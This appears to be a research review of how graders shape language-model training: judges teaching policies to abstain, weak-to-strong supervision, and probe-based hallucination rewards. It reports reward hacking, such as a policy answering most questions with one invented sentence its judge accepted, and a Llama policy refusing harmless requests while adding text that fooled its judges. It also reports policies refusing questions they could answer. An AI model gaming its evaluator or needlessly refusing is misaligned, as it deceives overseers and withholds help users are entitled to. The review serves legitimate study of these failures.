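A grader that knows the right answers might teach the policy which of its own answers to trust. To test this, Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a rule applied to the untrained policy. They sampled 32 answers from the untrained policy for each new question. The rule gave the most common answer, but abstained on the questions where the fewest samples agreed. It abstained on the same share of questions as the trained policy, for example 38%.

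The table shows how far the trained policies scored above or below this rule, in points of true reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Correcting one answer in every hundred adds one point.

| Trained with | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Choice of questions to refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +1.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
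| Judge with the reference answer | +1.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| The policy's own earlier votes | +0.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

No grader gave the policy a clear advantage. The totals for Sonnet and for the judge with the reference answer are within the margin of error, and the answer key's policies did slightly worse than the vote in all six combinations of policy and dataset. The policies refused more of the untrained model's confident mistakes than the rule did, but they also refused more of its confident right answers, which were six times as common.

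The last row is the baseline, because a policy trained on its own votes receives no outside knowledge. Compared with that baseline, changed answers added a net 0.4 points with the answer key, 0.8 with Sonnet and 1.2 with the judge that saw the reference answer. So these graders' knowledge added about one more right answer per hundred new questions.

This is because training, as in the code experiments, can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives. On a new question there is no verdict, so the policy has only its own confidence and whatever it has learned about similar questions. Training did let the policy decide in one attempt what had previously taken 32 samples.

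One in a hundred is not a general limit. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models and a third on questions from the same sources, and accuracy on new questions rose by about 10 points. Voting over 32 samples added little. They gave the models no option to abstain, trained them on up to 10,000 questions, and used a drift penalty 200 times weaker. A weak penalty also has risks. When Yue and Vance removed theirs, the accuracy of two Llama runs with a lenient judge fell from 75% to 39%.

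The two studies agree that training tends to fix questions the model could already sometimes answer correctly. Yang and colleagues found that the untrained model could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts. Training fixed about 52% of the failed questions whose right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, but only 6–13% of those whose right answer had never appeared.

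*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the result about choosing what to refuse. The original model would have answered 84.3% of the questions declined by a policy trained to abstain incorrectly. When a confidence measure based on repeated sampling withheld the same number of the original model's answers, 84.6% of them were wrong. Training's remaining advantage was better answers, which added about 5 points. This is more than Yue and Vance found, but the paper shares some authors with *Beyond Reasoning*, so the larger estimates in these two papers are not fully independent.

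### Twelve answers about former states

Before training, Llama answered "Rome" in all 32 samples when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. After training with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, all six trained copies said "I don't know". They also refused to name the capitals of Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but they still gave the capital of Kazakhstan.

None of these questions was in the training set. Of its 750 questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. It gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 0.96 probability of being correct, just short of the 0.98 it required.

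Yue and Vance then wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with any of four judges at the 35% cut, it refused to name 89–98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, and only 1–6% of the present-day ones. The Qwen policy refused to name 53–82% of the former-state capitals.

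Part of this loss comes from strictness alone. When the answer key rejected right answers at random, often enough to make the policies abstain as much as the judges' policies did, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals it had known and Qwen 19%. To isolate the effect of the judge's doubts, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions, removed the judge, and set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. Nothing else changed. The table shows the share of known, unseen former-state capitals that the policy then refused:

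| Former-state answers rejected, of twelve | Llama, strict copy | Qwen, strict copy | Llama, lenient copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | – |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | – |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The strict copy used the Mistral judge's rejections at the 35% cut, with two runs per cell. The lenient copy used the Qwen judge's rejections at the key-matched cut, with three runs per cell. In the lenient copy, the twelve verdicts alone raised refusals from 5% to 90%, while the policy abstained on 6–8% of ordinary test questions either way.

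Results from other hand-built graders show that which questions a grader rejects answers to matters more than how many answers it rejects. Some graders rejected answers to entire kinds of question but none about capitals. Policies trained with these graders abstained on about two thirds of all new questions, yet refused at most 2% of those about former-state capitals. When another grader made as many rejections as the Mistral judge but spread them over arbitrary questions, Llama refused 95% of questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day capitals. The policy learned to separate former states from other countries only when the grader rejected answers about former states and accepted answers about other countries.

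### More extreme than the judge

At the 35% cut, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with this judge then refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. Across the four judges, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state questions where its own judge would have accepted the answer.

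The value of "I don't know" may explain this. If a policy cannot tell which answers of a certain kind the judge will accept, it does best to answer every question of that kind when the judge accepts more than half of the answers, and none when it accepts fewer. At the 35% cut, the judges accepted fewer than half of the right answers about former states (13–45%) and more than half of those about present-day states (54–92%).

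The same arithmetic could explain why four rejections hurt Llama so much. Llama had answered only 12 of the 17 former-state training questions correctly. If the grader also rejected the other five answers, the four rejections would bring the total to nine of 17, just over half. But the explanation doesn't fit every run. At the key-matched cut, the OLMo judge rejected five of the 12 right answers, and Llama still refused only 7% of the unseen former-state capitals.

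The judges had much more effect on how often the policies answered than on their knowledge of the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" to force an answer from the trained models, Llama got 95% of the refused capitals right and Qwen got 90%.

### Losses that averages hide

At the key-matched cut with the Qwen or Mistral judge, Llama's true reward was 81–82 points, about the same as at the default cut, and it gave only a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused an average of 42% of questions about known former-state capitals with one judge and 38% with the other. With random rejections of similar strictness, it refused only 4–5%. Refusal rates varied widely between runs, from 10% to 68% with the Qwen judge. Training with the Gemma or OLMo judge did little damage at this cut.

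Abstention rates did not reveal the problem either. At the 35% cut, policies trained with the judges' rejections withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections that abstained equally often overall. The judges had mainly changed which correct answers the policies withheld.

A jury of five judges did not help. They voted on each answer, with cutoffs set so that the majority accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. Policies trained with it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the unseen former-state questions whose answers they had known. The judges mostly doubted the same answers: on PopQA, at least two of the other three main judges also rejected 76–88% of the answers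 that any one judge falsely rejected.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found similar overlap among nine larger models on language-inference tasks. Yue and Vance calculated that a looser jury would reject only two to four of the twelve, but did not train a policy with it.

The damage extended beyond questions about former states. On 2,569 fresh questions, the judges' Llama policies refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and almost unanimously. The figure was 42% with random rejections and 3% with the answer key. For Qwen, the three figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. At the key-matched cut, however, Llama refused no more of these questions than random rejections would explain.

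### When the answer key rejects right answers

An answer key can cause the same problem. The NQ-open key accepts only a few short phrasings and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. By the earlier formula, answering is then worthwhile only when the policy is at least about 80% sure.

These rejections occurred on questions of every kind, and the policies responded by refusing in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and ended with a slightly lower reward than it started with. Four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything. Those four had also lost knowledge: when forced to answer, they got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

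An overly literal key had a milder effect in *Beyond Reasoning*, where the policies could not abstain. Requiring an exact match raised Llama's accuracy on the same source of questions by 2 points, while having a model judge whether the meaning matched raised it by 16.

A high penalty for mistakes can also lead to blanket refusal. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics under a penalty so high that answering scored better than abstaining only above 90% accuracy. The model's accuracy reached about 80%, and it learned to abstain even on problems it had always solved.

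Recovering from this state is difficult because GRPO provides no learning signal when every sampled reply is "I don't know". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the drift penalty, which should pull the policy back toward its original behaviour, can also become ineffective.

### The form of an answer

The form of the answers that judges rewarded also affected how the policies answered new questions. When the answer key also accepted most wrong answers of at least five words, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

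After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences about twice as long as before, and according to the audit, about a third of its previously wrong answers became right. This was the largest gain over the 32-sample vote in the study, because Llama could apply the new form to any question.

A policy can also exploit the judge. One smaller policy, trained without a drift penalty, answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

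Yue and Vance put these effects on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| What the grader rewarded or rejected | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepts more than others | 9% |
| A strict judge's own false rejections | 17–27% |
| Long answers | 67% |
| Right answers to whole kinds of question, mostly rejected | 77–87% |

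The share rises with how easily the policy can recognise the pattern from the question or from its own answer.

### The policy as its own grader

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, a policy might do nearly as well with its own labels. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, they used that answer as the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This took 24,000 short samples, compared with up to 30,720 judge calls per training run.

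On average, the resulting policies scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, with an interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. None of the 18 runs collapsed. The policies still answered most questions about the capitals of former states, refusing 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of those they had known. Better graders still helped somewhat. Policies trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own votes, and policies trained with the judge that had the reference answer scored 3.1 higher.

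The method works only if agreement among samples is a reasonable guide to correctness. Yue and Vance define the calibration point as the number of agreeing samples at which the most common answer is right half the time. It was between 8 and 23 in five of the six combinations of policy and dataset. For Qwen on TriviaQA it was 29, so a cutoff of 20 rewarded many answers that were more often wrong than right. The policy trained with that cutoff learned to answer nearly every question and scored 3.4 points below the policy trained with the answer key. Raising the cutoff to 27 closed the gap.

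Across 20 settings, the vote came within one point of the answer key whenever the cut was anywhere from two samples below the calibration point to twelve above it. The method is not entirely label-free, because finding the calibration point requires some correct labels, and a hundred gave only a rough estimate.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same condition for other rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement. These rewards helped when confidence matched correctness and failed badly when it did not. In longer training, the gains rose and then collapsed, although the collapse did not occur with small datasets. Yue and Vance's runs were short, used few questions and fixed the votes in advance, so they do not show how the method would perform over longer training.

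### Checking rejections by kind of question

Yue and Vance recommend testing the judge before training by having it score the answers that the untrained policy gives almost unanimously, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. This needs no answer key, since about 90% of those answers were right. The strict judges rejected 75% of these answers on questions about former states, compared with 39–46% overall. Yue and Vance also recommend counting refusals for each kind of question after training, instead of relying on the overall rate.

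The first check only works if someone chooses the right categories. Of ten kinds of PopQA question, those about capitals had the lowest rejection rate in training, at 18%, because most of them concerned familiar countries. Yet Llama later refused 87% of the capital questions it had known in the fresh set, which were mostly about obscure places and former entities. The order of the ten kinds by rejection count matched their order by loss fairly well at the 35% cut, but hardly at all at the key-matched cut, where there were few refusals.

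Forcing a policy to answer can also help show what went wrong in training. If it then answers correctly, the problem is that it refuses questions it can answer. If it still fails, as in the collapsed NQ-open runs, training has damaged its knowledge.

### From trivia to longer answers

These results all come from one team and cover only short factual answers. The main policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and most settings had two to six runs. Three smaller policies showed the same pattern more weakly. Sonnet was a grader and also helped determine which answers were correct. However, human annotators agreed with its audit on 93% of the items they could settle, and the estimated contribution of a grader's knowledge stayed positive when the answer key alone determined correctness. Yue and Vance list many failed predictions. For example, they expected Llama to refuse at most 25% of the former-state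 capitals when the strict copy rejected none of the twelve, but Llama refused 31%.

Yue and Vance also looked for blind spots in a more open-ended task. Two untrained models responded to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. The judges' rejections of good answers to harmless requests were not concentrated in any category, so there was no blind spot for training to pass on, and Yue and Vance did not train a policy on the task.

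It is therefore still unclear whether the effect occurs in longer answers. A policy writing a biography can leave out a sentence, much as a trivia policy can answer "I don't know", and the policy in *Mask-DPO* did leave out correct claims. But nobody has tested whether policies more often leave out the kinds of fact that the judge doubts.

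## Judges no stronger than the model they train

On trivia questions, policies trained on their own earlier votes did almost as well as policies trained on an answer key, so a judge can be useful without knowing more than the policy. A judge that knows less than the policy is a harder case. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in 2023 because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In their experiments, a small model stood in for the people and a large one for the more capable system.

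### The gap between teacher and student

The small model, or teacher, first learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples. The large model, or student, learned from the teacher's labels alone. For comparison, Burns and colleagues also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for the student's score:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

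In an experiment with image models, the teacher, a model from 2012, classified 56.6% of test pictures correctly. A newer model scored 63.7% when trained on correct labels and 60.7% when trained on the teacher's labels. The teacher's labels therefore gave it 4.1 points of the possible 7.1-point improvement over the teacher, or 58%. A still stronger model scored 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with the teacher's, only 42% of the possible improvement.

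The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 text-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but they recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers.

The third task was reward modelling, in which the student learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. This task is the closest to preference training, because the student is learning to be a judge, and it had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy with these judges.

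### Which mistakes a student copies

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that is 60% accurate, learns from a teacher that is 70% accurate, and ends up at 75%. The proposed explanation is that each model has knowledge the other lacks. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both get 45 right, only the teacher gets another 25 right, and only the student gets another 15 right. If the student gains 20 of the teacher's 25 during training and loses 5 of its own 15, it finishes with 75. The ten questions that it gets right and the teacher gets wrong are ones it already got right before training.

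A student can keep such answers only if something stops it from fitting the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited labels from a consistent teacher, it would eventually learn to predict the teacher's labels perfectly, including the wrong ones.

A student may fail to copy its teacher's errors because it cannot tell the mislabelled items from similar ones. Suppose it gives every item in a group of eleven similar items the label that most of them received. If the teacher mislabels 30% of items at random, the majority label is right for 92% of such groups, so a student trained on labels that are 70% accurate is 92% accurate. If the teacher instead mislabels every item in 30% of the groups, the student stays at 70%. Only the first case meets Lang and colleagues' condition that wrongly labelled items have many correctly labelled neighbours.

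The student may also avoid copying the teacher's errors because the correct rule is simpler for it to learn than the teacher's version. A student that already represents whether a sentence is true needs only a small change to label sentences by their truth. To reproduce the teacher's labels exactly, it would also have to learn the gaps in the teacher's knowledge, which takes more data. This protection disappears if the teacher's mistakes follow a simple rule, such as accepting every long answer.

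Burns and colleagues tested how different kinds of labeling mistakes affect a student in a small experiment on science questions, where teacher and student were both simple classifiers reading features from the same language model. When the teacher could read only some of the features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the teacher. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random mistakes to the labels of a limited teacher. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the teacher's own.

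The language models in the main experiments fell in between. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have shared some of the teachers' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 more points of the performance gap in reward modelling and 15 more in text classification than training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels.

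Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not last, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The students may also have had an unfair advantage because their pretraining text already contained many correct human answers.

One remedy is to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did not help on every task. It presumably works, as the trivia policies' own votes do, because the model's confident answers are usually right.

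If a teacher makes mistakes only on hard items, discarding those items removes the mistakes but may not help the model improve on hard items. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better than before on the hardest puzzles.

### Preference labels from a very small judge

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, went further and trained policies on a weak model's labels. They used about 100,000 pairs of assistant answers in which people had marked the more helpful and harmless answer. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on the human labels for part of the data and used it to label the rest. They then trained policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on its labels through DPO, and trained a second set of policies on the human labels for the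 same pairs.

A separate reward model scored the policies trained on the small model's labels about as high as the others, and sometimes higher. When GPT-4 compared the two sets on 100 prompts, it chose each about half the time. Using larger judges, with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, made little difference, and OPT-125M sometimes did better than GPT-4 working from written instructions.

These results are surprising because the small judge agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, when random guessing would give 50%. Part of the explanation is that the disagreements mattered little. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times to choose the better answer, its choices were much less consistent on pairs where the small judge and the people disagreed. On those pairs, the separate reward model agreed with the small judge 44.3% of the time. Over all pairs, it scored the answer people preferred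 1.52 points above the other, and the answer the small judge preferred 1.23 points above the other. By that measure, the small judge's labels contained about four fifths as much signal as the human labels.

The experiment may also be insensitive to label quality. Tao and Li trained one policy only on pairs where the small judge contradicted the people:

| Training pairs | Average reward after training | Gain |
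|---|---|---|
| All pairs, small judge's labels | 4.84 | +2.61 |
| Only pairs where judge and people agreed | 4.78 | +2.56 |
| Only pairs where they disagreed | 4.01 | +1.79 |

Tao and Li take the last row as evidence that the contrary labels were useful. But on those pairs, the reward model scored the judge's preferred answers slightly lower, on average, than the answers the judge rejected. The gain more likely came from the stage before DPO, in which each policy learned to imitate the preferred answers. The table measures gains over the raw language model, and imitating almost any reasonable answers should help such a model respond like an assistant.

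Tao and Li say that their findings contradict the poor reward-modelling result of Burns and colleagues, and they question accuracy on human preference labels as a measure because the labels are noisy. Random noise can't explain the difference. If a share *n* of the test labels is wrong at random, an accuracy of *a* becomes *n* + (1 − 2*n*)*a*. The gap between teacher and student and the gap between teacher and ceiling both shrink by a factor of 1 − 2*n*, so the share recovered stays the same. The two studies probably disagree because Burns and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human choices, while Tao and Li measured how well it writes.

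### Weighting labels by confidence

If a weak judge's mistakes fall mostly on close calls, training should rely less on its close calls. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, do this by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = 2σ(s(w) − s(l)) − 1

Here s(w) and s(l) are the judge's scores for the preferred and dispreferred answers. Equal scores give a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. One low-confidence pair consisted of two identical replies, "You're welcome," so no label for it could have taught the policy anything.

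The judges, OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned from human labels on 30% of the data. The policies had 13 and 14 billion parameters. The table averages over three datasets and three training methods (DPO and two variants). Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred the trained policy's answer to one from the same model before preference training, so 50 means no improvement.

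| Labels | OPT-13B, judge with 125 million parameters | Qwen2.5-14B, judge with 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 57.7 | 73.9 |
| Weak judge, all pairs count equally | 57.1 | 74.4 |
| Weak judge, weighted by confidence | 61.5 | 76.7 |

In another comparison, smaller policies trained on weighted labels also beat policies trained on human labels for the entire dataset, by an average of 2.4 points for OPT and 5.5 for Qwen. The weak judges were trained on only 30% of those human labels.

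These differences are uncertain because each result comes from one training run. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels scores 64.4% in one of the paper's comparisons and 71.5% in another, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance. A direct comparison of the Qwen policies offers some support for the differences. On each of four datasets, the reward model scored the policy trained on weighted labels higher than the one trained on human labels for more than half of the prompts.

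The weighted and unweighted rows of the table also differ in how the judge was trained. The unweighted row uses Tao and Li's method, which compares how likely the judge is to write each answer. Afzali and colleagues trained the judge to output a score directly. On the combined helpful and harmless data, their OPT judge agreed with people on about 64% of pairs, compared with 52% for Tao and Li's method. Labels barely better than chance therefore produced policies about as good as human labels did, which is another reason to doubt that this kind of test can detect bad labels.

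The table also does not show whether the weak judge's labels were good or whether its confidence merely picked out the most instructive pairs. Training on human labels for the pairs the judge was confident about would help distinguish these possibilities.

"Weak" describes these judges' size better than their skill at the task. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its average agreement with people only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Model size seems to make little difference in predicting which answer a person will prefer, so the policy wasn't learning from a judge much worse than the available alternatives.

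The judges did much worse on text unlike their training data. In the experiments above, they labelled answers from an existing dataset. When they instead labelled fresh answers from a 3-billion-parameter policy during training, the policy scored 55.1% on the assistant data and 46.2% on summaries. With a ready-made reward model, also of about half a billion parameters, it scored 85.3% and 66.9% under the same conditions, so the weak judge's small size was not the main problem. Afzali and colleagues attribute the poor results to the change in the text, and show that the policy's answers look quite different from the dataset's in a standard text representation. GRPO always trains on fresh answers, so this limitation would affect most reinforcement learning methods in use.

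Weighting by confidence doesn't remove a judge's bias when the judge assigns high confidence to its biased choices. When Afzali and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the judge's training data so that harmful answers counted as preferred, the judge preferred harmful answers more often and the policy became more harmful. Raising the mislabelled share from 5% to 20% lowered the policy's harmlessness score from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it. The mix of training data also affected the policy without deliberate mislabelling. A judge trained mostly on helpfulness data produced a policy that was 3.5 points more helpful and 4.4 points less harmless than one trained equally on helpfulness and harmlessness data.

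The 64% agreement and the policy's 77% measure different tasks, so they don't show that the policy exceeded its judge. A 14-billion-parameter policy surely writes better answers than a half-billion-parameter judge could, which is the middle sense of "better than its judge", but it would have done so before training too. Neither study tested whether the policy behaves well on the kinds of questions where its judge prefers the wrong answer.

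### Labels read from the policy's own activations

A judge can also use the policy's own knowledge, by reading it from the model's internal activations instead of asking for a verdict in words. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They built the judge and trained the policy in four steps:

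1. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out about five million checkable spans, such as names, dates and citations. It labelled 65.5% of them supported and 22.9% unsupported, and the rest remained undecided.
2. Two probes learned to imitate these labels from Gemma's activations. One finds the spans, and the other estimates whether each span is a hallucination.
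3. Gemma reconsidered the unsupported spans, and could stand by the claim, retract it or correct it. Gemini graded the retractions and corrections, and two further probes learned to predict its grades.
4. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote new answers, the first two probes flagged suspicious spans, and the policy wrote 32 responses to each flag. The other two probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores supplied most of the reward.

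During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the policy could change its score only by changing its text, not by changing its own activations to mislead the probes. Gemma also checked in words that each response was readable and specific.

The method's main advantage is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost at least $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

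### From the grader to the probes

Errors can enter this system when Gemini labels a span and when a probe imitates Gemini. Gemini checked every span twice, and Prasad and colleagues treated a span as undecided if the two verdicts conflicted. As with the majority votes in *ANAH-v2*, a mistake that Gemini makes both times still becomes a label. Prasad and colleagues also checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with Gemini.

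The hallucination probe matched the labels well on held-out data, scoring the hallucinated span above the supported one in 94% of pairs. In use, it had to apply a fixed cutoff, rely on the other probe to find the spans, and read activations from the trained policy instead of the original model. Under those conditions it caught 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of the spans it flagged were hallucinated. As verdicts on claims, these results give a false acceptance rate of 44% and a false rejection rate of about 2%, for a J of about 0.54.

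Gemma's activations contained information that its written verdicts did not. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged hallucination and used the probes to choose the best. The share of flagged hallucinations that the model properly corrected or retracted rose from 17% with a single response to 34%. When Gemma chose by rating its own responses from 1 to 10, the share was only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written ratings hallucinated more than before.

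The activations were not enough by themselves, though. The two reward probes were trained to interpret them using more than 600,000 responses that Gemini had graded. The judge therefore combines knowledge from the policy and a much stronger model, and is "no stronger than the policy" only in that its only input is Gemma's activations.

### From the probes to the policy

The trained policy properly corrected or retracted 52% of the caught hallucinations with a single response to each flag. The untrained model reached 34% with the best of 256 samples, so training improved the handling of flagged errors more than choosing among samples did.

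The policy also learned to withdraw true claims that the probe wrongly flagged. Gemma stood by 37% of these claims before training and almost none afterward. The share fell because standing by a claim earned no reward, even when the claim was true. The harm was limited because the probe raised only about one false alarm per answer.

A bad retraction can also spoil the text that follows. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy wrote that it was not familiar with any such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting its claims. Prasad and colleagues saw this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

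The step reward could have encouraged another shortcut, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. By training step 60, the policy was properly retracting about half the caught hallucinations and correcting fewer than 3%. The designers had anticipated this, so they capped the reward for retractions and added an adjustable penalty that held retractions to about 40% of responses. Corrections then became more common.

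### What makes up the 58%

Prasad and colleagues report that their system reduces hallucinations by 58%. Averages from their three runs show where the reduction comes from:

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with its corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
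| After subtracting resolved errors and adding true claims withdrawn | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the first 10% is a change in what the policy writes unaided. The policy still made about 63 claims per answer, so it did not achieve this by saying less, as the policy in *Mask-DPO* did on biographies. The change was a side effect, because the reward applied only to the policy's responses to flags, not to its first answer. Learning to correct errors apparently made the policy slightly less likely to make them. Ordinary fine-tuning on Gemini's graded examples had no such effect in the one run that used it.

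The 35% comes from the text already in the policy's context. Once an answer contains a few corrections, the model continues more carefully and makes slightly fewer claims. This also happens without training. When the untrained Gemma used the same probes and inserted its own clumsier corrections, its hallucinations fell from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer, and the overall reduction, calculated the same way, was about 31%. The probes and inserted corrections alone can therefore produce more than half of the 58%. Training adds about 27 points, 17 of which appear only while the probes are running.

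The full system also chooses the best of 32 responses to each flag, but this adds little. With a single response, the reduction is still about 57%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final result with the same prompts and search tools it had used to label the training data. If it wrongly labels some kind of claim as unsupported, the probes learn to flag that kind of claim, the policy learns to withdraw it, and the final score improves. So the 58% strictly measures a fall in what Gemini labels as hallucination. Gemini also compared the original model's answers with the trained policy's uninterrupted ones and preferred the trained policy's 50.9% of the time, which suggests at least that training did not damage the answers' general quality.

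The trained policy is better than the model whose activations its judge used during training, which supports the middle sense of "better than its judge". This result is not evidence that the policy is better than Gemini, which supplied the labels.

The published figures also allow a rough test of whether the policy improved where its judge is wrong, which is the strongest sense. In uninterrupted answers, the hallucinations that the probe catches fell from 10.9 to 9.6 per answer, or 12%. Those it misses fell from 6.6 to 6.2, or about 6%, with a decrease in all three runs. Some of what the policy learned thus seems to have carried over to errors that its judge misses, but the percentage drop was half as large and amounted to less than half a claim per answer. The counts do not track individual claims through training, so the policy may also have left some of those claims out and made others.

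## When the evaluating judge shares the training judge's errors

In *Features as Rewards*, Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the labels and graded the result. Using a different model for grading helps only if the two models make their mistakes on different answers.

Suppose a policy gets 40 of 100 answers right. One judge trains it and another evaluates it. Both accept every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones, so each gives the policy a score of 52. After training, the policy still gets 40 answers right, but the training judge now accepts all 60 wrong ones. If the evaluating judge's errors are unrelated to the training judge's, it still accepts 12 of the wrong answers, and its score stays at 52. If it shares three quarters of the training judge's false acceptances, it accepts 45 of them, and its score rises to 85. In both cases, the evaluating judge accepted 20% of wrong answers before training.

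### A gold standard that the policy also fooled

Something like the second case happened in an experiment that Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as their "gold standard" and treated its scores as the truth. It scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, then used them as judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Each answer received one overall score. Throughout training, both the small judge and the gold standard scored the policies on 1,000 held-out requests.

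Some of the judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Others, with 1.7 to 8 billion, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold standard's.

Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the top score from their own judge. With judges that scored immediately, the policies' scores from the gold standard eventually collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither judge size nor a drift penalty prevented it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold standard's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

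The reasoning judges had worked by the experiment's own measure, but Liu and colleagues found that a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge was refusing harmless requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. The pattern held across 100 answers they inspected. The gold standard's instructions already included a warning against answers crafted to win high scores, and further changes to the instructions did not help.

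The policy also fooled a judge from outside the experiment. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The table gives win rates after an adjustment for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a reasoning judge that compares two answers | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
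| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The 89.6% has a confidence interval of 87.2% to 91.3%, so sampling error does not explain it. On the creative-writing score alone, a small model appears to have caught up with the leading models of early 2025. The policy did much worse on the hard prompts, and the policies built on the two Qwen models did not match its benchmark results. But the Llama policy trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored close to o3 on both sets of prompts, again by writing text that misled GPT-4.1.

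### Copying the gold standard's reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied how the judges learned. Agreement in this table is a standard measure of how closely a judge's scores match the gold standard's, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

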